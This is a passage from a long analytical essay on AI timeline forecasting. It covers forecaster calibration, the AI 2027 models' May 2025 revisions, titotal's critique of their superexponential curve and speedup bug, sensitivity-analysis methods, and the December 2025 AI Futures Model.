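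The software hit rates may not apply directly to these forecasts, though. The developers in Jørgensen's 80 percent group gave a median minimum of 112 hours and a median maximum of 176, a factor of 1.6, while Lifland's narrowest gap interval spans a factor of eight. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that a very wide range would look like incompetence to a manager, a pressure that Lifland and Jurkovic clearly did not face.

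Direct evidence on the accuracy of AI forecasts is mixed. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a check years later found that only one of their 90 percent intervals had proved wrong, the one for the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not yet mastered. That is an excellent record, but the check was lenient, because an interval for a milestone AI hasn't reached can't be proved wrong until its upper end has passed.

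Forecasts of benchmark scores have done worse. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions of AI performance on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress, and the actual results fell far into the right tail of their distributions. The AI experts were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

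A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 169 participants and the first 38 questions with known answers. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts in the field 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The four results are closely related, so one unexpectedly fast period could explain them all. Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, which gives some support to forecasts based on trends in benchmarks and time horizons.

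In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90 percent intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. It was too early to check the answers, but Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, could already tell that many of the intervals were too narrow, because they didn't overlap with one another and so couldn't all be right.

Forecasters did better over a single year in a survey run by the AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the best score was 1.13. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The medians were too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62 percent against 82) and for the annualised revenue of three leading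 AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). These are medians of a crowd, so they don't test anyone's intervals. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, which suggests that skill at predicting next year's benchmarks can't settle a disagreement about the following decade.

Lifland has an unusually good record on short-term questions. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, which covers 2020 to 2022, he reported ranking ninth on the forecasting site Metaculus and judged that he might be slightly underconfident on yes-or-no questions. He got regular feedback on how often he was right on those questions, but none on his estimates for the gaps, because nobody had yet crossed one.

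## May 2025: changing the assumptions one at a time

In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland revised both of the models that he and Jurkovic had released. Peter Johnson, an outside critic, had suggested or inspired all of the changes. Lifland reported how far each change moved the median date, which made the revision the first systematic sensitivity test of the forecast.

| Model | April median (80 percent interval) | May median (80 percent interval) | Most likely year |
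|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | 2026, then 2027 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to beyond 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | 2027, then 2027 or 2028 |

The medians moved 18 and 15 months later, but the upper end of the time-horizon model's interval moved 13 years later. The new median for the benchmarks-and-gaps model is in 2030, the same year as Lifland's all-things-considered forecast from April. Both models still gave a roughly 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

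| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 months | +8 months |
| Superexponential growth can start later | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty in software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50 to 55 percent | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for labour growth | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for compute growth | 0 | +2 |
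| Uncertainty in how fast doubling times shrink | +1 | +1 |

The rows add up to 21 and 13 months instead of 18 and 15. Lifland attributes the difference to sampling error, because each figure comes from 5,000 runs and could be off by a month or two. Seven errors of that size could easily produce the mismatch, but so could interactions between the changes. The one-month entries may not reflect real effects.

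### Diminishing returns to research

The largest change concerns how much a company gains when AI speeds up its research. In the April models, a company that did research twice as fast also improved its software twice as fast, for as long as the speedup lasted. The AI Futures Project later said it hadn't realised it was making this assumption. The assumption is generous because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

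The May models assume instead that each doubling of the total research effort so far produces the same amount of progress, a rule Lifland took from Davidson's takeoff model. If $Q$ is the total effort so far and $E$ is the effort per year, including AI help, then

$$\text{software progress} = k \log_2 Q, \qquad \text{rate of progress} \propto \frac{E}{Q}.$$

AI help raises $E$ immediately, but the extra work accumulates in $Q$, which gradually cancels the gain. Suppose a company's research effort has been doubling every year, and AI then permanently doubles its research speed. In the April models, the company makes two years' worth of normal software progress in the first year and six years' worth in the first three. Under the new rule, it makes 1.6 years' worth in the first year and 3.9 in the first three. Its lead over a company without AI never exceeds one year, because doubling $E$ at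 most doubles $Q$, and $Q$ doubles in a normal year anyway.

Speedups still matter in the May models because AI help keeps increasing. Each increase brings a further gain, but the gain no longer compounds indefinitely.

The time-horizon model was probably more sensitive because it depended more on speedups, though Lifland didn't say why. In its April version, nearly five years of progress at the 2024 pace took 28 months. In the other model, about 20 of the 44 months before the median date pass before AI saturates RE-Bench. Lifland set the saturation date directly, so the pace of research doesn't affect it.

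The new schedules for labour and compute changed the results of only the benchmarks-and-gaps model, probably because they mostly lower growth in later years, after the median run of the time-horizon model has finished.

### Letting superexponential growth start later

In the April models, 45 percent of Lifland's runs were superexponential from the first day, whatever time horizon AI had at that point. A reader exposed the problem with this assumption by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a test titotal describes in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The change adds 36 doublings, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, which is implausibly soon for an AI with such a short horizon, and the median moved only to 2035. On the superexponential curve, the extra doublings add just 8 months at Lifland's median doubling time, because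 the whole curve reaches infinity after 45 months.

Lifland thought the arguments for superexponential growth were stronger at long horizons, so he agreed that its probability should depend on the horizon. In the May version, 25 percent of runs are superexponential from the start and 10 percent are subexponential. Most of the others begin with exponential growth and switch to superexponential growth when the horizon reaches a randomly chosen length. In total, about 90 percent of runs become superexponential if they continue for long enough.

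One possible switching point is 0.045 work-months, or about 7 hours. A run that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months takes about 22 months to get there. It then takes another 31 or 32 months to reach Lifland's median requirement of 10 years. The total is 53 months, compared with 37 for a run that is superexponential throughout and 73 for one that is exponential throughout.

The change therefore removes some of the fastest runs and speeds up many of the slow ones. In the time-horizon model, which starts at 15 minutes, losing the fast runs had more effect, so the median moved later. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts its time-horizon calculation at a median of 2.7 hours, where more runs have switched or are about to. It also uses the growth curve for only one of its gaps, so the same change moved its median a month earlier.

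In the last row of the table, adding uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink moved each median by only a month, because a spread around the same central value produces both earlier and later dates, which largely cancel at the median. Changing the central value has a much larger effect. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last, a fully superexponential run takes 51 months at the 2024 pace. At 10 percent it takes 37 months, and at 20 percent it takes 22.

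### Turning growth assumptions off

Lifland also ran the revised models without superexponential growth, without AI research speedups, and without either. He concluded that superexponential growth mattered much more in the time-horizon model than in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, while speedups were important in both. Tests on the April models give a rough idea of the size of these effects. The AI Futures Project reported that, with every input at its median, the time-horizon model forecast January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. In titotal's test of the benchmarks-and-gaps model, removing speedups moved the median by four years.

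A simplified version of the April time-horizon model shows why it was useful to turn off both at once. The table gives the months needed to reach a 10-year horizon, without the cost and speed gap or the 2029 slowdown. The speedups cut each total by 48 percent, as they did in the April code.

| Growth curve | Without speedups | With speedups |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 months | 38 months |
| Superexponential | 37 months | 19 months |

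The full model gives 19 months. Turning off superexponential growth adds 19 months and turning off speedups adds 18, but turning off both adds 54, which is 17 more than the sum of the separate effects. The model with neither gives 73 months. Adding superexponential growth to that model removes 36 months and adding speedups removes 35. Subtracting both effects from 73 would leave 2 months, whereas the full model gives 19.

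The two assumptions interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the other. Their effects multiply because speedups remove the same percentage whichever curve applies, so reporting percentages instead of months would make the two tests consistent. That doesn't work for every interaction. For example, the 2029 slowdown has no effect on a run that finishes in 2028, but it can add years to one that hasn't finished by then.

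Even a correct one-at-a-time result therefore holds only for the values given to the other assumptions. In the December 2025 model with Kokotajlo's settings, for example, switching from superexponential to exponential growth moved the median for an Automated Coder (an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff) from 2029 to 2034. But the exponential version gave 2030 if he also assumed a doubling time of about 4 months, in line with the recent trend, so the size of the delay depends on which trend a forecaster extends.

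### Measuring influence across all the runs

Fixing one input at several values and sampling the rest as usual reduces the dependence on a baseline. Thomas Kwa did this with the eight-parameter model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The date depended most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate a further share of the work. The first is the same issue that produced the largest change in Lifland's table. A high value for the first parameter put the median only in 2034, and Kwa thought a date after 2036 would require high values for both.

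Rank correlation needs no extra runs. The forecaster sorts the simulated runs by the value of one input, sorts them again by arrival date, and compares each run's positions in the two lists. If $d$ is the difference between a run's two positions and $N$ is the number of runs, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means a higher input always goes with a later date, −1 means it always goes with an earlier one, and 0 means there is no consistent trend. Because the method uses ranks instead of dates, a few runs that end centuries from now can't dominate the result. However, it can miss an input that delays the milestone at both high and low values, and it doesn't measure interactions between inputs.

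It would also give misleading results for Lifland's gaps, because he sampled them with a correlation of 0.7. The parallel-projects gap has a median of only 1.4 months and adds little to the total, but it tends to be long when the other gaps are long, so its rank correlation with the total would be roughly 0.75. A reader could mistake this gap for one of the main causes of delay.

Variance-based methods ask how much of the uncertainty in the result would disappear if the forecaster learned the true value of an input. The first-order Sobol index of an input $x_i$ is

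$$S_i = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x_i)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the result. The numerator is the variance that would remain, on average, after learning $x_i$.

Suppose AI needs either 5 or 15 more doublings, each doubling takes either 2 or 6 months, and all four combinations are equally likely. The total is then 10, 30, 30 or 90 months, with a mean of 40 and a variance of 900. If the forecaster learns that AI needs 5 doublings, the total must be 10 or 30 months, which has a variance of 100. If it needs 15, the total is 30 or 90 months, with a variance of 900. The average remaining variance is 500, so the index for the number of doublings is $1 - 500/900$, or 44 percent. The doubling time has the same index by the same calculation. The remaining 11 percent of the variance comes from the interaction between the two, because 10 extra doublings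 take 20 months at the faster pace and 60 at the slower one.

The shares also depend on how the forecaster measures the result. The logarithm of the total is the sum of the logarithms of the two inputs, so on a log scale each input accounts for half the variance and the interaction disappears. When an AI forecast has a very long tail, the variance of the arrival date mostly reflects the runs with the latest arrival dates, so its Sobol indices would mainly show which inputs can delay the milestone by many decades. A forecaster who cares about the next few years could instead use the logarithm of the waiting time, or whether the milestone arrives before 2030.

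In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used a yes-or-no result of this kind to study whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, with no growth in computing power or human staff. It did in 49 percent of 200,000 runs. Of his six uncertain inputs, the rate of decline in the compute AI needs for the same work had an index of 45 percent. Learning the other five together would remove 24 percent of the variance. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between that rate and the other inputs, which one-at-a-time tests would have missed. Growth in the time horizon had an index of about zero, because growth was usually fast enough anywhere in its range.

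Nobody seems to have published a variance-based analysis of the April or May models. The website for Davidson's takeoff model has a Monte Carlo analysis and a page on the importance of each parameter. The December model's developers also published a basic sensitivity analysis. Sobol indices would be hard to interpret for benchmarks and gaps because the gaps are correlated, so learning the length of one also gives information about the others.

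The April time-horizon model has fewer inputs, so a rough calculation is possible. The table uses Lifland's distributions for the doubling time and the required horizon, and gives times at the 2024 pace, before any speedups or slowdown. The last column assigns equal probability to the exponential and superexponential curves and omits the subexponential one.

| Source of variance | Exponential only | Superexponential only | Either curve |
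|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 67 percent | 89 percent | 49 percent |
| Required horizon | 26 percent | 9 percent | 13 percent |
| Choice of curve | – | – | 21 percent |
| Interactions | 7 percent | 2 percent | 16 percent |

The doubling time has the most influence in every column. Its interval is far narrower than the one for the required horizon, but the horizon affects the date only through its logarithm. More evidence about the doubling time would narrow this forecast more than a better estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

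### Changing the equations

All of these methods vary the inputs a model already has. None would have found the April models' largest problem, because those models had no input for diminishing returns and effectively assumed with certainty that there were none. When Lifland changed the equations, the time-horizon median moved by 13 months, more than twice the effect of any other change in his table.

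The December 2025 model moved the date again, mostly for similar reasons. At median settings, its date for the superhuman coder was about five years later than that of the April time-horizon model with superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project attributed roughly one year of the difference to new parameter estimates, one to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and two to smaller effects of AI assistance, including diminishing returns. It attributed the last year to counting the compute needed for experiments, which the April models had left out.

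Forecasters can sometimes turn a choice of equation into a parameter, so that a sensitivity test can vary it. The December model has a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, and one value gives exponential growth. Kwa found that changing this setting alone could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine the setting's value, so he left them out of his own model.

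Kwa's model tests how much the choice of equations matters. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the December model, and excludes both superexponential growth and full automation. It still gave a median of 2032 for 99 percent automation of AI research and development, and Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. The agreement between the two models is somewhat reassuring, but some of his changes may have cancelled out. He made several deliberately cautious assumptions, but he also let extra compute make up more fully for a shortage of labour, which pushes towards earlier dates.

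Sensitivity tests are also reliable only if the code does what its authors intended. The May revision kept the faulty formula for AI speedups, and neither Lifland's table nor his on/off comparisons revealed the error. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters' later reply, puts the corrected time-horizon median at November 2029 and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at about 30 percent, down from about 55, with all the corrections included. The faulty formula had a nine-month effect, larger than that of any change in Lifland's table for the time-horizon model except diminishing returns.

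## June 2025: the dispute over the growth curve and the evidence behind it

Lifland's tests in May mostly varied the inputs to the April models, but the harshest criticism of 2025 was of the equations and the evidence for them. In June, titotal, a computational physicist who had read the code as well as the write-up, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks of its launch, and titotal objected to readers basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". Lifland and Kokotajlo responded in a comment soon afterwards, and the AI Futures Project published a full answer in December, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

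The authors accepted most of titotal's mathematical findings. The two sides still disagreed about two questions that calculation can't settle: how much weight superexponential growth deserves, and whether a forecast with so many inputs set by judgment is worth publishing.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The April models' superexponential curve fits infinitely many doublings of the time horizon into 45 months. titotal rearranged the sum to give the horizon directly. If $H_0$ is the starting horizon, $T$ the first doubling time, $a$ the shrinkage per doubling (10 percent) and $t$ the months of progress at the 2024 pace, then

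$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{a\,t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-a)} = 15\text{ minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}.$$

The bracket shrinks to zero at 45 months, which makes the horizon infinite. After that the formula gives complex numbers, as titotal found when calculating the horizon for 2030. This doesn't affect the simulation, because each run stops when the horizon reaches the requirement. titotal also accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period.

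The more serious problem is that the limit, $T/a$, depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required one. An AI that started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years would still get there within 45 months. This is why the median in the 15-nanosecond test was only 2035. Most of the delay in that test came from the exponential runs, each of which needed another 13 years of progress at the 2024 pace.

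The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the starting doubling time. Its reasons for expecting acceleration depend on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. It argued that the whole curve should shift later, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would have a doubling time of about 16 years and would take about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

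That answers the nanosecond test, but not the problem of an ordinary measurement error, where the doubling time is known and only the level of the horizon is in doubt. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a later statistical reanalysis, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes instead of 15. Starting from 0.8 minutes would add 19 months on the exponential curve but less than 3 on the superexponential one. METR staff questioned such a low figure, and a statistician who works with METR got 80 percent horizons about twice METR's own for recent models. This disagreement hardly changes the date on the superexponential curve, because that date depends almost entirely on the doubling time and the shrinkage. The April models fixed the shrinkage at 10 percent in every superexponential run.

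titotal later asked what could cause growth like this. At the median settings, the horizon rises from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks of progress at the 2024 pace. A company could hardly gather much more computing power or data in that time, or train an entirely new model. It's a good question, but it concerns a part of the curve that the forecast rarely uses. On the way to Lifland's median requirement of 10 years, every doubling takes about four weeks or more.

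### Too few data points to choose a curve

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the superexponential formula. It fitted best with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and a shrinkage of 8.4 percent, which aren't far from the values Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen. The other was a curve of titotal's own, "quadexp", which accelerates more gently and never reaches infinity. The difference in fit was negligible, but by 2030 the horizon is infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second.

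titotal made the same point more broadly with six curves, without endorsing any of them. Each can be plausibly justified if the forecaster may also explain away some of the data. The table shows when each curve reaches the horizons required by Jurkovic (about 250 hours) and Lifland (10 years).

| Curve | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, with each doubling 20 percent shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
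| April superexponential model with speedups, at Jurkovic's medians | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal summed up the range as "in less than a year" to "never". The fastest curve has since failed, because mid-2026 passed with horizons far short of either requirement. The AI Futures Project said it liked this part of the critique and that it would have been at home on its own blog. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought that forecasters were, if anything, still understating the uncertainty. So nobody in the dispute claimed that the data could pick out the right curve.

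More data hasn't made much difference. The reanalysis of METR's results fitted four curves to data on models up to GPT-5.2: an exponential, two that can accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. On average, the first three reach a 50 percent horizon of one month between November 2027 and September 2028, a spread of 10 months. They reach a horizon of 125 years between December 2029 and July 2032, a spread of about two and a half years. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon.

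The same analysis tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the fit simply returned the range of dates assumed at the start. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* had proposed a curve of this kind,

$$H = C\,(t_S - t)^q,$$

where $t_S$ is the date of infinity. This is the April curve in different notation, with $t_S$ at 45 months and $q = -6.58$. Another reader found an error in that fit and concluded that a plain exponential was the better description.

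The newest measurements are the most informative about whether growth is accelerating, but they are also the least certain. In early 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Human completion times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that a systematic error in them could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025.

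### Reasons to expect acceleration anyway

Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that it was unreasonable to assign more than about 5 percent probability to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Lifland replied that he mostly agreed about the data. He had given superexponential growth a 45 percent probability because of conceptual arguments, so those arguments affect the forecast more than the fit does.

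Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that AI companies now release models sooner after training them, and that allowing for this would make the trend look more superexponential. It has the opposite effect. If a company releases two models 24 months apart, the first 7 months after finishing it and the second 1 month after, it finished them 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. titotal pointed out the error, and Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument. They also agreed that the faster growth since 2024 was weak evidence for a superexponential trend, since it could equally be a one-time gain or a new, faster exponential.

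They kept the argument that longer tasks may need few new skills. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which learn from examples. Tutorials for short tasks are plentiful, and an amateur can get through a week's job by following them, while a year-long job takes experience. titotal also calculated that the April curve makes going from one-month to two-month tasks 60 percent easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The assumption is still strong, but the correct figure is about 40 percent, because each doubling is 10 percent easier than the last and five doublings leave 59 percent of the original difficulty.

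In December Lifland extended the argument. He thought that doubling a one-minute horizon mostly takes specialised knowledge, while doubling a 1,000-year horizon mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. A long project uses those skills repeatedly, at every level, so improving them should help with nearly all long tasks. He gave the same answer to titotal's complaint about the May revision, in which many runs become superexponential only after the horizon has grown.

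Lifland tried to put numbers on this intuition before working out what they implied for the curve. His comparison of hour-long tasks with week-long ones implied that each doubling is about 7 percent easier than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30 percent. If each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last until the horizon reaches two weeks, and 30 percent less from then on, a first doubling time of 4.5 months brings AI to a 10-year horizon after 37 months at the 2024 pace. A constant 10 percent reduction gives the same total. The April curve was therefore a good summary of Lifland's intuitions about the total time, though not about the path. This agreement is not evidence that the intuitions are right.

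A second argument is that growth must eventually be faster than exponential if an AI can ever do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them. METR argued in its original time-horizon paper that such an AI has an infinite time horizon by definition, and an exponential never becomes infinite. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument but didn't rely on it. METR measures an AI's absolute success rate, and even people succeed less often on longer tasks, so a very capable AI might still succeed less than 80 percent of the time on extremely long ones.

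By December they thought that unlikely. Imagine a human coder working 100 times faster than normal, who can make 100 independent attempts at a task in the time allowed and can tell when one has worked. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^{100},$$

which is above 80 percent whenever $p$ is above 1.6 percent. A superintelligent AI should be at least as good as this coder, so its success rate might never fall below 80 percent at any length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* avoids the difficulty by comparing AI with people's actual success rate at each length. It accepts that superexponential growth isn't yet well supported on METR's own measure.

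*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* contends that the argument somewhat assumes its conclusion. If exponential growth can't lead to superintelligence, horizons may grow faster than exponentially, or the current trajectory may not lead to superintelligence. The argument also gives little indication of when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until the horizon is far beyond 10 years, in which case the infinite end point wouldn't affect the date of a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project admits that this is conceivable but doubts that the change would be so abrupt.

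METR similarly thinks the argument for eventual acceleration is good but that there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be. That strength greatly affects the forecast. When *AGI both does and doesn’t have an infinite time horizon* changed the shrinkage from 8 percent to zero in the model that replaced the April ones, the date of superintelligence moved from July 2034 to after 2045. Giving superexponential growth substantial weight seems reasonable to me only as a judgement about skills, and someone who doesn't share Lifland's intuition has no strong reason to accept it.

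### Running the speedups backwards

Nothing in the speedup equation is tied to April 2025, so titotal also ran it backwards. It gave a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI progress had become 66 percent faster since then. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster. titotal calculated that for the equation to give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be 1.17, which is almost no speedup.

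This mathematical contradiction led the authors to the bug in their formula. The intended formula can't give a multiplier below 1, however far back it goes. To test it, they collected six people's estimates of the research speedup from earlier AI models, and the corrected curve roughly matched them. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three of the group's trainees, so the match shows only that the model now fits its authors' beliefs, which may be inaccurate.

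The correction also changed how well the models matched past time horizons. With the bug, the exponential curve had fitted the history fairly well and the superexponential one poorly. Fixing it made the superexponential curve fit much better, while the exponential one missed the earliest points. The AI Futures Project put the good fit down largely to luck, because nobody had tested it before publication. It also found a smaller mistake in how the simulation used the starting multiplier of 1.1. The multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, but the simulation applied it on top of the 2024 pace, which already included some help from AI.

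The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give a backward test. titotal thinks a model started in 2022 should imply the same course of progress as one started in 2025. The authors regard such tests as useful but not decisive, because the early measurements come from different and much simpler tasks. Mowshowitz agreed that titotal's objection to the speedups was technically correct, but didn't think a curve describing future acceleration had to match the past. Even on the authors' view, the test was worth running, because it exposed the bug and required no new data.

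### Judged dates and a graph from outside the model

In the benchmarks-and-gaps write-up, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, to AI scores on RE-Bench. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and fitted the rest. When titotal fitted the ceiling too, it came out barely above the scores AI had already reached. Lifland objected that such a low ceiling was impossible, since METR's reference solutions score 1.0. Both points are sound. A forecaster can't estimate the ceiling from the scores alone and has to assume one, and any ceiling below 1.5 would mean that AI never saturates the benchmark.

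titotal then found that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve at all. The code reads in an interval that each forecaster set by hand:

| Source | 80 percent interval for saturation |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal first wrote that the write-up had left these intervals out, then retracted this after the authors pointed to the table that contained them. The authors agreed that they hadn't made the role of the fit clear, and reworded the text to say that it had informed their dates but not determined them. They defended the adjustments themselves. Lifland, for example, thought the fit was too certain. His judgement didn't make the forecast more dramatic, since his median for saturation was about half a year later than the middle of the fitted range. Jurkovic's was about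 half a year earlier.

titotal also asked why the model had a RE-Bench step at all, when it could have started from current time horizons. The authors basically agreed, explaining that the step was partly left over from an earlier version and that they had been short of time. A related complaint was that Lifland's version seemed to freeze progress for two years. It put the horizon at less than 3 hours around the start of 2027, when steady doubling from 15 minutes would already have reached more than 6 hours. This turned out to be a difference in units. The model measured tasks by the time top experts need, and the authors estimated that METR's measure would give a figure perhaps five times as high, or about 13 hours.

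The graph on the AI 2027 website was more clearly wrong. It showed past time horizons with a curve rising towards a superhuman coder in March 2027, and its caption stated that each doubling was 15 percent easier than the last. The forecasting models used 10 percent, and no simulation had produced the curve. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and omitted the two oldest AI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Alexander and Kokotajlo later cited new measurements near the curve as support for the forecast, although Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to tell.

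Lifland confirmed that he had meant the curve only as a rough illustration, and the authors apologised. They later discovered that it didn't match its caption, because their code had applied the 15 percent to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. In their defence, they noted that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so the new measurements would have looked more favourable to short timelines beside a real simulation. That is true, but the measurements mostly showed how fast horizons were doubling and could not show whether the doubling time would keep shrinking.

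### Whether to publish a model built on judgement

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes. The corrections moved the time-horizon median by a total of more than two years, which the project described as normal in a young field. It still thought its model was one of the best available. titotal had already answered that kind of defence, arguing that if this was the best forecasting could do, perhaps people shouldn't take forecasting very seriously. In physics, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with data before anyone acts on it, and titotal thought this one had neither.

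Lifland answered that people have to act on some view of AI timelines, whether or not they state it. Law school, for example, requires a large investment up front for benefits spread over a whole career. A 10 percent chance that AGI arrives before graduation may not change someone's decision to go, but a much higher chance might. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. Lifland preferred using a flawed model, with adjustments, over relying on intuition alone, and Mowshowitz argued much the same.

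How much the errors matter depends on the decision. Correcting them lowered the forecast chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55 to 30 percent. That could reverse a plan that makes sense only if early arrival is more likely than not, but not one that is worthwhile at 10 percent. In June, Lifland said that his revised model still gave more than 10 percent without any superexponential growth, although the code still contained the speedup bug at the time. Someone who accepts his other inputs could therefore reject the disputed curve and still have reason to prepare for early arrival.

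titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty instead of a rival forecast. The authors agreed with the advice but found it hard to apply without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, or that the short timelines of many AI company researchers deserve at least a little weight, and these lead to very different plans. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the response suggested choosing the plan with the best worst case across a range of plausible distributions. That makes the advice more precise, but someone still has to decide which distributions are plausible.

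A stronger argument against publishing is that the model may add little to its authors' intuitions. One commenter argued that if forecasters choose the function, choose parameters that feel right, and get a result that is very sensitive to both, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the parameters towards his existing beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to. Readers who already trust his judgement learn little more from a simulated median, and others may mistake the simulation for independent evidence. The authors have since added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

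Other people can find contradictions in an explicit model, which is one clear advantage it has over a hand-drawn graph. titotal could not have shown that the speedup equation disagreed with Jurkovic's estimate if either had been private. But this mainly helps people who have time to read the code, and most of AI 2027's audience saw only the story and the graph.

The two sides also disagreed about how complex the model should be. titotal counted nine parameters in the full time-horizon model, compared with 11 data points, and argued that adding more parameters would make it worse. The authors agreed that simpler models are better when other things are equal. But they thought that if they left out an important factor, they would have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards, and critics couldn't examine that adjustment.

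## December 2025: the gap list is replaced by one model of research progress

At the end of December 2025, a single model, the AI Futures Model, replaced both of the AI Futures Project's April timelines models and the takeoff simulation published with them. The new model simulates how an AI company's chips and staff produce better AI, and has no list of missing abilities. Its milestones are levels of ability that the AI reaches during the simulation.

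The main milestone is now the Automated Coder. In the model, this is an AI that could use 5 percent of the company's computing power to do as much coding on its own as the present staff could do without AI. This is less demanding than the superhuman coder milestone, which also requires the AI to be far faster and more numerous than the company's engineers.

### From chips and staff to a date

Each run begins with projections of the company's computing power and human workforce. Both grow more slowly in later years because investment, chip production and hiring can't keep expanding at today's rates. The model divides computing power in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders.

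The model first calculates how much coding gets done. AI handles a share $f$ of the coding tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Extra work on one task only slightly compensates for too little work on another. If AI did its share instantly, the model would multiply coding labour by $(1-f)^{-1.5}$, or 2.8 when AI does half the tasks. The model then takes roughly the square root of the result, because doubling the number of coders helps less than doubling the speed of each one.

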